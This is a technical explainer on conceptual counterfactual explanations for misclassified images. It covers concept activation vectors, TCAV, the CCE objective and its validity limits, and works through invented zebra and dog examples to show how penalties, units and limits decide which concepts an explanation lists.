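# Conceptual counterfactual explanations for misclassified images

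## Classifier errors, concept vectors and counterfactuals

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, crocodile or hunting dog. A conceptual counterfactual explanation (CCE) explains one of the classifier's mistakes using concepts that a person can name, such as water, stripes or blur. It lists concepts that would correct the answer if they were added to or removed from the network's internal representation of the picture. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) proposed the method in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* as an alternative to what they describe as developers' ad hoc practice of looking through many errors by hand and guessing at the reasons.

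The main illustration used by Abid and colleagues is a photograph of a zebra that a network labels as an African hunting dog. Stripes are a concept to add here, and polka dots or "dogness" are concepts to remove. The slides for their conference talk contain a second zebra, to which a network assigns a 78% probability of being an African crocodile. The method gives a concept a positive score if adding it helps the correct class and a negative score if removing it helps. For this image, field scores 0.43 and water scores −0.79. By these scores, the network would have given "zebra" a higher probability if its representation of the picture had contained more field and less water. The slides suggest that a developer might therefore train on zebras from more varied environments and take care with the background.

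The method thus identifies only which named concepts would have to be present to a different degree inside the network for it to classify this one image correctly. That may not explain why the network erred, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

### Embedding and head

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the usual design of a visual classifier as a backbone, which extracts features from the image, followed by a head, which turns the features into a prediction. Abid and colleagues cut the network at a layer of their choice and write b for the part below the cut and t for the part above it. For a picture x, the bottom part computes the embedding b(x), a vector of numbers. The head t converts this vector into one probability per class, so that the whole network is

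f(x) = t(b(x)).

In most of their experiments, the cut lies just before the output of ResNet18, a common 18-layer network already trained to classify photographs in the large ImageNet collection. The head is then only the final classification layer. The cut is this late because, as Wan and colleagues note, the top layers of the backbone are more likely to carry semantic information, which is why research on the backbone mostly targets them.

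Splitting the network in two makes it possible to change the embedding without changing the image. Adding a vector v to b(x) and running only the head gives t(b(x) + v), the output the network would give if the bottom part had produced b(x) + v. There may not be a real photograph that produces this embedding.

### Learning a concept vector

The numbers in an embedding have no labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find the direction in embedding space that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes, using only example pictures. An analyst collects a positive set of striped objects and a negative set, which can be random photographs. The bottom part of the network converts both sets into embeddings. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these embeddings to find a flat boundary that separates the striped examples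 from the others as well as possible. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV). The example pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes.

Abid and colleagues apply this method with a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, and scale each vector to length one. By default, they use 100 positive and 100 negative pictures per concept. Their list for natural photographs has 170 concepts: objects such as mirror or person, settings such as street or snow, textures such as stripes or metal, and image qualities such as blurriness or greenness. They test each concept vector on pictures not used to train it and discard any with an accuracy below 0.7. The remaining 168 vectors form the concept bank.

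The same boundary also yields a measure of how much of a concept an embedding contains. If c is the concept vector and φ the intercept, a constant that fixes the position of the boundary, the margin of a picture x is

c · b(x) + φ.

The margin is the signed distance of the embedding from the boundary. A positive margin counts as "concept present", a negative one as "concept absent". In an invented two-dimensional example, b(x) = (2, 1), c = (0.6, 0.8) and φ = −1.5. The margin is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the picture counts as striped. In this framework, "adding stripes" means only shifting the embedding along c. Since c has length one, adding 2c raises the margin by 2, to 2.5.

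The procedure returns a vector for any two sets of pictures, even if the "concept" pictures were chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept vector repeatedly, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its measured relation to a class is consistent across the runs. Abid and colleagues use an accuracy threshold to check that the vector separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Neither check guarantees that the vector represents only the named concept. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures showed executives in suits.

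Despite these weaknesses, the linear approach remains the basis for essentially all methods that look for predefined concepts in an already trained vision network, according to Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*.

### TCAV and its sensitivity score

Kim and colleagues developed concept vectors for a method of their own, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It rests on a slope. Let h<sub>k</sub> be the logit of class k, that is, the raw score that the network afterwards converts into a probability. The sensitivity of class k to a concept, for one picture x, is the rate at which this logit changes as the embedding moves in the direction of the concept vector:

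S(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [h<sub>k</sub>(b(x) + εc) − h<sub>k</sub>(b(x))] / ε = ∇h<sub>k</sub>(b(x)) · c.

If S(x) is positive for zebra and stripes, a very small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. TCAV then reports the share of all pictures of a class for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score of stripes for zebra is 0.9. This score depends only on the sign of S(x), not its size.

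A score of this kind can help explain why a classifier tends to make a certain error. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of lesion that doctors associate with a higher level, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this lesion less weight. Because the score describes the class as a whole, it does not identify which retinas were misgraded because of the lesion.

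Using S(x) for a single picture, without aggregation, does not solve the problem. The slope describes an infinitesimal step, so it does not show how far the embedding would have to move before the decision changes, and it does not account for whether the picture already shows the concept. If the cut lies just before the output, the logit is also a linear function of the embedding. Its gradient is then the same everywhere, so S(x) is the same for a correctly classified zebra and for the one labelled as a crocodile.

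### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have led to a different output. The idea comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that a rejected loan applicant could use without understanding the model. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

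Finding it is an optimisation problem. For an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, one searches for an alternative input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a wrong output and the second penalises distance from the original input. One raises the weight λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues recommend summing the absolute change in each variable divided by that variable's typical spread. This tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

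The smallest change depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. One student has a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39.0 and a prediction slightly above the mean. Under plain squared distance, the smallest change that makes the prediction exactly average lowers the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. When the distance is adjusted for the spread of each variable, the smallest change lowers them to 3.0 and 34.0 instead. The unrestricted search also produced impossible values, such as 0.3 for a race variable that can only be 0 or 1, so Wachter and colleagues had to force that variable onto permitted values.

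A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's decision depends on its inputs, and one can state it without knowing about causes in the world outside the model. It covers only some of those dependencies. If the search finds a change that leaves an attribute unaltered, that is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision.

### Why pixel changes explain little

Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with image classifiers, because the inputs are pixels. Researchers call the smallest change that alters a photograph's label an adversarial perturbation. It typically adjusts a great many pixels so slightly that a person can barely see the difference, yet the network returns an entirely different class. The altered image is formally a counterfactual, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network labeled the zebra a crocodile, because the two pictures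 look the same. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they conclude that counterfactuals need further research before they can reliably serve as explanations for this kind of data.

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for an answer, stay closer to what people can see, but they too can fail to show which concept mattered. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, then tested them on pictures without captions to see whether they had relied on the object or the text. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of both. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment shows that people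 can see where the important pixels are and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the network used, but it covered only two types of saliency map and an artificial task, so it doesn't settle how useful such maps are in general.

### CoCoX, the forerunner

One remedy is to state the counterfactual in terms of concepts, as Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020) did in *CoCoX*, two years before the CCE paper appeared at a conference. Given an image that a network assigns to one class, *CoCoX* looks for the minimal set of concepts to add or delete so that the network assigns it to another specified class. The paper calls this set a fault-line, a term from cognitive psychology for the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

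*CX-ToM*, a follow-up by Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a picture that a network classifies as a goat. To change the answer to "sheep", one has to add wool, which forms a positive fault-line, and remove the beard and horns, which form a negative one. The explanation for the user is that the network answered "goat" and not "sheep" mainly because wool is absent and a beard and horns are present.

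CoCoX extracts its concepts automatically from a training dataset. According to *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), it treats feature maps from the network's last layer as candidate concepts, uses Grad-CAM to locate them in the image, and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set that changes the prediction.

CCE shares this general idea, but its concepts come from example pictures that the user chooses. It therefore does not need the training data, which a hospital that downloads a finished model will often not have. CCE looks for changes that would lead the model to the correct label, since its purpose is to explain an error. It scores the concepts through an optimisation that weighs correcting the answer against the number and size of the changes. Abid and colleagues also restrict the search with validity constraints,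 which forbid adding a concept the picture already contains, removing one it lacks, or going beyond amounts seen in real pictures. According to them, CoCoX has no equivalent constraints and handles only individual pictures, whereas CCE can also process a batch of errors together.

Interest in comparing two classes through concepts has continued since. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), for example, deals with pairwise class decisions, again using automatically extracted concepts.

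### Spurious correlations

Abid and colleagues make their strongest claims about errors caused by spurious correlations, which are links between a class and an incidental feature that hold in the training data but not in general. They created one by training a network on five kinds of animals, with snow in every picture of a dog. The network correctly classified 76% of new pictures of dogs in snow but only 12% of pictures of dogs without snow, which is worse than picking one of the five animals at random.

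If this network misclassifies a dog on a lawn, a high positive score for snow would be the informative explanation. A similar explanation may apply to the zebra in the slides if the training pictures showed zebras in fields and crocodiles in water. The two scores are compatible with this, but the slides include no count of the training pictures that would confirm it.

How to fix a classifier depends on why it makes errors. Abid and colleagues describe a pathologist whose downloaded model performs poorly because the hues of his images differ from those in the training data. He can adjust the colours and keep the model. If a model has instead learned to rely on a feature such as snow, its developers may have to retrain it completely.

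## How concept scores are computed for one misclassified image

To explain one error, CCE searches for 168 concept scores, one for each concept vector in the bank. Each score sets how far the embedding moves along its vector, and the head then classifies the shifted embedding. CCE looks for scores that give the correct class a high probability with few, small shifts.

The preprint *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) sets three requirements for the result. The head should give the shifted embedding the correct label (correctness). The shifted embedding should contain realistic amounts of each concept (validity). The change should involve only a few concepts, so that a person can understand it (sparsity). The calculation takes the correct label as an input, so someone must already know it. The method also applies to images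 for which the network's confidence in the correct class is merely lower than the user would like.

### The bank and the unit of a score

Of the original 170 concepts, only mouse (0.68) and awning (0.66) fall below the accuracy threshold of 0.7, which Abid and colleagues chose because it worked well in practice. The remaining concept vectors vary considerably in quality. On pictures held back from training, classifier accuracy is 1.00 for polka dots, 0.98 for water, 0.91 for stripes, 0.90 for field and 0.84 for snow. Flag and bag pass with 0.70, so about three in ten held-back pictures fall on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. These errors carry over into the explanations because CCE uses the same boundary to determine whether a picture already contains a concept.

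The margins of different concepts also have different ranges. A shift of 2 along one concept vector may exceed anything in real pictures, while the same shift along another may be unremarkable. Abid and colleagues therefore multiply each unit-length vector c by d<sub>max</sub>, the largest margin of that concept in the pictures used to learn it:

scaled vector = d<sub>max</sub> · c.

A score of 1 for redness means a shift equal to the largest amount of redness observed in the example set, so the unit depends on the single most extreme picture.

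For the zebra that a network misclassified as a crocodile, the score of 0.43 for field means a shift toward field by 43% of the largest field margin, and the score of −0.79 for water means a shift away from water by 79% of the largest water margin. Because these two margins may differ in length, the scores do not show which shift was longer or which did more to correct the prediction.

In an invented example, a network has two classes, zebra and dog, and a two-dimensional embedding. The log-odds of zebra over dog, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the first coordinate minus the second. A picture of a zebra has the embedding (1, 2), so its log-odds are −1 and the network gives zebra a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The network therefore misclassifies the picture as a dog.

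The bank for this network contains two concepts. Stripes has the vector (1, 0), a margin of −2 in this picture and a largest observed margin of 4. Dogness has the vector (0, 1), a margin of 1, a largest observed margin of 3 and a smallest of −2. One unit of stripes is therefore the shift (4, 0), and one unit of dogness is (0, 3). If w<sub>s</sub> is the score for stripes and w<sub>d</sub> the score for dogness, the log-odds after the change are

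−1 + 4w<sub>s</sub> − 3w<sub>d</sub>.

Adding stripes and removing dogness both help zebra.

### The objective

CCE chooses the list of scores w that minimises

−ln p<sub>y</sub>(w) + α · Σ|w<sub>i</sub>| + β · √(Σw<sub>i</sub>²),

with every score inside its permitted range. Here p<sub>y</sub>(w) is the probability of the correct class after the shift. The defaults are α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

The expression −ln p<sub>y</sub> is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. It equals 1.31 when zebra has a probability of 0.27 and falls to 0.03 at a probability of 0.97. The L1 penalty, based on the sum of absolute scores, adds 0.1 for every unit of score. Because it grows at this rate even for scores near zero, a concept that improves the loss too little gets a score of exactly zero. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared scores, adds a smaller penalty.

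Abid and colleagues call the combination an elastic net, although their formula doesn't square the L2 norm as the usual elastic net does. With β at 0.01, squaring it makes little difference. In the zebra example, it changes the score for stripes from 1.14 to 1.11.

These penalties are small compared with the gain from a confident correct answer, so the search continues past the point where the label changes. In the example, a stripes score of 0.25 gives each class a probability of 0.5, and any higher score yields the label "zebra". The optimal score is more than four times that. A CCE is therefore usually larger than the smallest change that would correct the answer, although counterfactual explanations are often described as smallest changes.

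The objective also does not guarantee a corrected prediction, because it weighs the classification loss against the penalties. In the example, if one unit of each available concept moved the log-odds by less than 0.13, any shift would add more in penalties than it removed in loss. All scores would then be zero, and the model would still classify the zebra as a dog.

### The limits on each score

Before the search begins, CCE uses the validity constraints to set an allowed range for each concept's score. The score must be at most 0 if the concept's margin m in the image is positive, and at least 0 if m is negative.

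Under the default settings, each concept can move in only one direction, so the sign of any non-zero score is fixed before the search starts. The positive score for field (0.43) means that the concept classifier found no field in the zebra photograph, and the negative score for water (−0.79) means that it found water.

The other end of the range keeps the concept within amounts seen in real pictures. Since c has length one, a score of w changes the margin from m to m + w · d<sub>max</sub>. For an absent concept, the new margin must not exceed the largest one observed:

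m + w · d<sub>max</sub> ≤ d<sub>max</sub>, and so w ≤ (d<sub>max</sub> − m) / d<sub>max</sub>.

For stripes this gives (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. The limit is above 1 because the picture starts on the "absent" side of the boundary. A shift of 2 brings it to the boundary and a further shift of 4 brings it to the most striped example.

The same reasoning gives the lower limit for a concept that is present. If d<sub>min</sub> is the smallest margin observed, the new margin must not fall below it:

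m + w · d<sub>max</sub> ≥ d<sub>min</sub>, and so w ≥ (d<sub>min</sub> − m) / d<sub>max</sub>.

For dogness the result is (−2 − 1)/3 = −1. A score of −1/3 brings dogness to the boundary, and −1 takes it to the level of the least dog-like example picture, so removal can go well past the point where the concept counts as absent.

The published formula for the lower limit, equation 6 in the paper, differs from this derivation. Abid and colleagues print d<sub>min</sub> in the denominator as well:

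(d<sub>min</sub> − m) / d<sub>min</sub>.

The smallest margin is negative because the example set includes pictures without the concept. When the concept is present, the numerator is also negative, and the quotient is always greater than 1. For dogness it is (−2 − 1)/(−2) = 1.5. The score would then have to be at least 1.5 and at most 0, which is impossible. A program that enforced one limit after the other could never return a negative score, whichever limit came last.

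However, Abid and colleagues report negative scores, including −0.79 for water and, in a medical test, a negative score for "lateral view" on all 150 misclassified chest X-rays. The printed value would be the correct size of the largest removal if removals were measured in units of the smallest margin, since 1.5 times −2 is the required shift of −3. Perhaps someone copied the formula for the upper limit and replaced "max" with "min" throughout. The printed form looks like a misprint, unless the released code shows otherwise, so the calculations below use the derived limit.

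Each limit takes account only of its own concept's score, so where concept vectors overlap, other scores can still push a margin out of its range. The limits also depend on a classifier that labels each concept "present" or "absent", and this classifier can be wrong. If the stripes classifier had wrongly labelled the invented zebra as already striped, adding stripes would be forbidden, and the correction would have to come entirely from the dogness score. The explanation would change from "add stripes" to "remove dogness", with a score of −1, even though the embedding and the head were the same.

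An offset κ, 0 by default, can be raised to require stronger evidence before the method forbids adding or removing a concept. Adding is then forbidden only if the margin m is above κ, and removing only if m is below −κ. Abid and colleagues suggest the average positive margin in the example pictures as one possible value for κ. With κ = 1.5 for dogness, the margin of 1 would rule out neither change, and the score could lie anywhere between −1 and (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. However, raising κ means CCE may again propose adding something the picture already shows, the kind of explanation Abid and colleagues set out to prevent and test separately.

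### The search

With the limits in place, CCE finds the scores by projected gradient descent, which repeats two operations until the scores settle:

- Compute how the objective responds to a small change in each score, and move all scores a little in the direction that lowers it. The default learning rate is 0.01. A momentum setting of 0.9 carries part of each step over into the next.
- Clamp the scores: set any score above its upper limit to that limit, and any score below its lower limit to that limit.

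Suppose the search for the invented zebra starts with both scores at zero. Zebra has a probability of 0.27, which is 0.73 short of certainty. Adding stripes raises the log-odds by 4 per unit, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 4 × 0.73 = 2.9 per unit. Removing dogness lowers the loss at a rate of 3 × 0.73 = 2.2 per unit. Ignoring the penalties, the first step moves the stripes score to +0.029 and the dogness score to −0.022. Both are within their ranges, so clamping changes nothing, and the probability of zebra rises to 0.31. If the stripes classifier had judged stripes present, clamping would have reset the stripes score to zero after this step and every later one.

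The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Abid and colleagues report that the search takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on a single processor, and that the concept vectors need to be learned only once for each network.

### The result for the zebra

As the probability of zebra rises, the shortfall from certainty shrinks, and with it the benefit of any further change. The search settles where an additional bit of stripes reduces the loss by exactly as much as it costs. When stripes is the only concept with a non-zero score, its price per unit is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. If p is the probability of zebra, the balance is

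4(1 − p) = 0.11, and so p = 0.9725.

This probability corresponds to log-odds of 3.57, and the stripes score is (3.57 + 1)/4 = 1.14. This score is below the limit of 1.5, so the limit does not change it.

At this point, removing dogness would lower the loss at a rate of 3 × 0.0275 = 0.083 per unit, less than the 0.1 per unit that the L1 penalty would add. Dogness therefore gets a score of exactly zero. No other combination of scores gives a lower objective, because the objective in this example is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

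The alternatives compare as follows. The last column gives the value of the objective, which the search makes as small as possible.

| Change to the embedding | Stripes score | Dogness score | Probability of zebra | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Just enough stripes for a tie | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Dogness removed as far as allowed | 0 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
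| One unit of stripes | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| CCE optimum | 1.14 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Both concepts at their limits | 1.5 | −1 | above 0.99 | 0.27 |

Removing dogness alone raises zebra from 0.27 to 0.88, which corrects the error. Yet the explanation gives dogness a score of zero, the same score it would give a concept that has no effect on the head's output. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that dogness has no effect on this network's predictions.

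Whether dogness appears also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose one of the dog example pictures had a dogness margin of 5, raising the largest observed margin from 3 to 5, and nothing else changed. One unit of dogness would then be a shift of 5, and the lower limit would be (−2 − 1)/5 = −0.6. Removing dogness could still shift the embedding as far as before, but the penalty would be smaller because it applies to the score, and the same shift would now have a smaller score. The optimum would become −0.60 for dogness and +0.40 for stripes, again with zebra at 0.97. One such picture would therefore change dogness from an unlisted concept to the one with the largest score in absolute value.

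When the search ends matters just as much. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) describe CCE as the same weighted shift along concept vectors and read a score as the amount of a concept one must add or subtract to change the prediction. Their method, CounTEX, derives concept directions from short text descriptions instead of example pictures. Like CCE, it combines cross-entropy with L1 and L2 penalties on the scores, but it doesn't limit the scores based on whether a concept is present. It also penalizes the distance between the original and shifted embeddings, and it ends the search as soon as the predicted class changes.

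This stopping rule alone would produce a different list for the invented zebra. Early in the search, changing either concept's score reduces the loss far more than it adds to the penalty, and the scores grow roughly in the ratio 4 to 3. With small steps, the classes become equally likely at about +0.16 for stripes and −0.12 for dogness. Stripes accounts for the whole correction only if the search continues. The shorter search therefore includes both concepts that could correct the error, while the completed search reaches high confidence with the smallest penalty. Stopping a CCE run before the scores settle could likewise leave in concepts that the optimum excludes.

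### What positive, negative and zero scores mean

The calculation changes only the embedding, although Abid and colleagues describe it as adding concepts to the image or removing them. With the default settings and a completed search, "adding" and "removing" have narrower, exact meanings.

A positive score w means the concept classifier labelled the concept absent and the correcting change moves the embedding towards it by w times the concept's largest observed margin. At the end of this move, with all other scores held at their final values, the loss is still falling at a rate of at least 0.1 per unit. A negative score means the classifier labelled the concept present and the change moves the embedding away from it, with the same minimum rate of improvement. The size of the score measures the length of the shift in the concept's own unit. How much the shift contributes to the correction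 also depends on how strongly the head responds to that direction.

A zero means that the correcting change includes no separate shift along that concept vector. This can happen because the head does not respond to the concept, because other concepts correct the prediction more efficiently, as with dogness, or because the only shift that would help is not allowed. For example, the network that learned to recognise dogs by the snow around them might misclassify a dog standing in snow because the animal is partly hidden. The snow classifier should detect the snow, which rules out a positive shift. Snow can then get a zero even though this network relies on it more than on almost anything else. The zero makes sense when explaining this one error, since a lack of snow was not the problem, but it would be misleading as a description of what the network has learned.

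Kim and colleagues go beyond these definitions in writing that such an explanation shows the "root cause" of a misclassified image's incorrect prediction. The scores specify one of several sufficient changes, and the penalties, limits and units determine which one. In the example, "too few stripes" and "too much dogness" both accurately describe the embedding, and the choice between them depended on the effect of one unit, which was 3 for one concept and 4 for the other.

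### The single-concept score

Abid and colleagues also define a simpler measure, which they call "CCE (Univariate)". It tests one concept at a time and involves no search. One adds a full unit of the concept to the embedding and records the change in the probability of the correct class y:

single-concept score = t(b(x) + d<sub>max</sub> · c)<sub>y</sub> − t(b(x))<sub>y</sub>.

The method repeats the procedure for every vector in the bank and ranks the concepts by the result. Unlike TCAV's sensitivity score, this score measures the effect of a step as large as the largest margin observed.

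For the invented zebra, adding one unit of stripes raises the log-odds from −1 to 3 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.95, so the single-concept score for stripes is +0.68. Adding one unit of dogness lowers the log-odds from −1 to −4 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.02, so its score is −0.25. This score reflects the influence of dogness, which the joint calculation leaves at zero.

This measure also has weaknesses. The picture already has a dogness margin of 1, and the added unit raises it to 4, beyond the largest margin of 3 in the example pictures. CCE's limits on joint scores would forbid this step. The scale is also lopsided, because when the correct class starts at a probability of 0.27, it can rise by 0.73 but fall by only 0.27. The dogness score of −0.25 is close to the lowest possible value, yet it looks modest beside +0.68. Since the measure only adds concepts, it does not show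 that removing dogness would have raised the probability of zebra by 0.61.

With more than two classes, a concept's single-concept score and joint score can have opposite signs. Suppose a network gives an orange-tinted photograph of a zebra logits of 0 for zebra, 2 for dog and 1 for tiger, so the zebra probability is 0.09. Adding one unit of stripes raises the zebra logit by 4 but the tiger logit by 6, which lowers the zebra probability to 0.05. Removing one unit of orangeness instead lowers the tiger logit by 8, which raises the zebra probability only to 0.12. Making both changes raises it to 0.88. Stripes would therefore have a negative single-concept score but a positive score in the joint explanation. Both scores are correct, because the first measures the effect of adding stripes to the original embedding and the second treats stripes as part of a combined change.

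### One set of scores for a batch of errors

A developer with fifty misclassified zebras may prefer one explanation for all of them to fifty separate lists. For this purpose, Abid and colleagues replace the loss for one picture with the average loss over N pictures:

(1/N) · Σ<sub>j</sub> [−ln p<sub>j</sub>(w)] + α · Σ|w<sub>i</sub>| + β · √(Σw<sub>i</sub>²).

Here p<sub>j</sub>(w) is the probability of the correct class for picture j after the shift. The penalties are the same as before, but a single list of scores w applies to every picture. A positive score for field means that moving all fifty embeddings towards field by the same amount improves the predictions enough, on average, to outweigh the penalties. Abid and colleagues intend this to describe a model's biases more generally than analysing individual pictures can.

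The shared scores also need shared limits, which Abid and colleagues get by averaging the limits for the individual pictures. This weakens the validity rule. Suppose a batch contains two pictures with stripes margins of −2 and 3, and the largest and smallest observed margins are 4 and −3. On their own, the first picture's score could range from 0 to 1.5 and the second's from −1.5 to 0. The averaged range is −0.75 to 0.75. A shared score of 0.75 is therefore allowed, although it adds stripes to the second picture, which already has them, and raises its margin from 3 to 6, above the largest observed value. A score of −0.75 is also allowed, although it removes stripes from the first picture, which has none.

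Averaging can also hide errors with different causes. If half of the zebra images need more field and the other half need less, no single shift along the field vector helps them all, and the shared score may be close to zero while the individual scores are large. The batch version works best for errors that have something in common, such as the misclassified members of one class, which is how Abid and colleagues use it.

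## What the algebra of the method implies

The invented zebra example showed that penalties, limits and units can determine which concepts an explanation lists. Some of the method's properties hold for every picture and can be proved with simple algebra. The results below on linear heads, equivalent score lists and joint limits all follow from the formulas and default settings in the paper by Abid and colleagues, who do not state these results themselves.

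### The same effects for every picture

For the experiments with five kinds of animals, Abid and colleagues retrained only the final classification layer of ResNet18. Since the cut lies just before this layer, the head is linear up to the logits. With a<sub>k</sub> as the list of weights for class k, the logit of that class is

a<sub>k</sub> · b(x) + constant.

CCE adds the shift w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub> for each concept i, where w<sub>i</sub> is the concept's score, d<sub>i</sub> its largest observed margin and c<sub>i</sub> its unit-length vector. The logit of class k then changes by

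Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>i</sub> · (c<sub>i</sub> · a<sub>k</sub>).

One unit of concept i changes the logit of class k by d<sub>i</sub>(c<sub>i</sub> · a<sub>k</sub>), which depends only on the concept's example pictures and the network's weights, not on the picture x. With 168 concepts and five classes, there are 840 of these fixed numbers. The dot product c<sub>i</sub> · a<sub>k</sub> is TCAV's sensitivity score, so each effect is that score multiplied by the largest margin d<sub>i</sub>.

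Suppose snow has a largest margin of 4, and its vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the dog weights and −0.1 with the cat weights. One unit of snow then raises the dog logit by 2.0 and lowers the cat logit by 0.4, so the log-odds of dog over cat rise by 2.4, whether the photograph shows a dog on a beach or an empty street.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, where their method edits embeddings and renders the results as images. When the classifier is linear in the embedding, an edit changes its score by the step length times the dot product of the edit direction and the classifier's weights.

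A CCE depends on the picture only through the starting logits and the limits on the scores. Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, the network's five output probabilities and the picture's 168 margins determine the explanation. Without the limits, two pictures of dogs that the network classifies as cats with the same five probabilities would get identical explanations, whatever else the pictures showed.

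An explanation for a dog classified as a cat therefore largely describes how the network's dog weights differ from its cat weights. This is useful for finding a general flaw, such as a reliance on snow, but it is weaker evidence of what went wrong in a particular photograph. Fifty misclassified dogs are also not fifty independent tests of the method, because all fifty explanations depend on the same 840 numbers.

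If a network has only two classes, the single-concept score ranks the concepts in the same order for every picture of a given class. It ranks them by their TCAV slope for the log-odds multiplied by their largest margin. With five classes, the order can vary between pictures of the same class because it also depends on which wrong classes have high probabilities.

The result does not hold for every network. In the same paper's skin-disease classifier, the head after the ResNet18 backbone has an extra layer of 256 units with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The active units vary from picture to picture, so the same concept can help the correct class in one picture and hurt it in another.

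### Many score lists give the same correction

Adding the same number to all five logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only four differences between logits matter. At most four independent directions in embedding space can therefore affect the output. A ResNet18 embedding has 512 dimensions, so movement in the other 508 or more directions doesn't change any probability.

Fixing the five corrected probabilities in advance gives four equations in the 168 concept scores, one for each of these four directions. This leaves at least 164 degrees of freedom, although the limits rule out some of the solutions. The loss in CCE depends only on the probability of the correct class, so fixing that probability gives just one equation, even for a network with a thousand classes or a non-linear head.

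As an invented example, take a network with two classes, dog and cat, and suppose that a correction has to raise the log-odds of dog by 2.4. One unit of snow adds 2.4 and one unit of mountain adds 2.0. Three of the possible score lists are:

| Snow score | Mountain score | Rise in log-odds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.132 |

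The network's output is the same in all three cases. CCE picks the first list because its penalty is 0.008 lower than the second's and 0.022 lower than the third's. Mountain then gets a zero, as dogness did for the invented zebra.

Abid and colleagues forced this kind of substitution by removing snow from the concept bank and then explaining the errors of the network that had learned to recognise dogs by snow. On average, mountain now ranked first, followed by car, dog, minibike and headlight. For a network trained on dogs with beds, removing bed brought up sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. They regard such concepts as hints at the missing one, which is plausible for mountain and sofa but less so for minibike and headlight. The method can still find a correction without snow because other concept vectors can supply the same few directions, whether or not their names relate to snow.

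The penalties and limits do single out one list, since the complete objective has exactly one minimum when the head is linear. At this minimum, as with stripes for the invented zebra, the rate at which a further change would reduce the loss equals its price for every concept that has a non-zero score and has not reached a limit:

rate = 0.10 + 0.01 · |w<sub>i</sub>| / √(Σw<sub>j</sub>²).

The rates of all these concepts therefore lie between 0.10 and 0.11 per unit, and the relative sizes of their scores depend on small differences between these rates. If only two concepts have non-zero scores and their rates are 0.108 and 0.106, their scores are in the ratio 4 to 3. A third concept with a rate of 0.099 gets a score of zero. Since a concept's rate is proportional to its largest margin, a 2% larger margin would give the third concept a non-zero score, provided its limits allow the change.

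### Overlapping concepts and joint limits

Concept vectors are not usually perpendicular to each other, so a shift along one also changes the margins of others. If the unit vectors for grass and green have a cosine of 0.6, moving 2 units along grass raises the green margin by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In general, the margin of concept i changes by

Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> · d<sub>j</sub> · (c<sub>i</sub> · c<sub>j</sub>).

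The validity constraints, however, restrict each score separately. Suppose a photograph has a green margin of 1.0, the largest observed green margin is 2.0, the grass classifier finds no grass, and grass has a cosine of 0.6 with green. CCE forbids a positive score for green because green is already present, but it can still move 2 units along grass. This adds 1.2 units of green and raises the margin to 2.2, above the observed maximum, yet the explanation would still show a zero for green. If field and tree also have a cosine of 0.6 with green, and CCE moves 2 units along each of them as well, the green margin reaches 4.6, even though every score may still be within its own limit.

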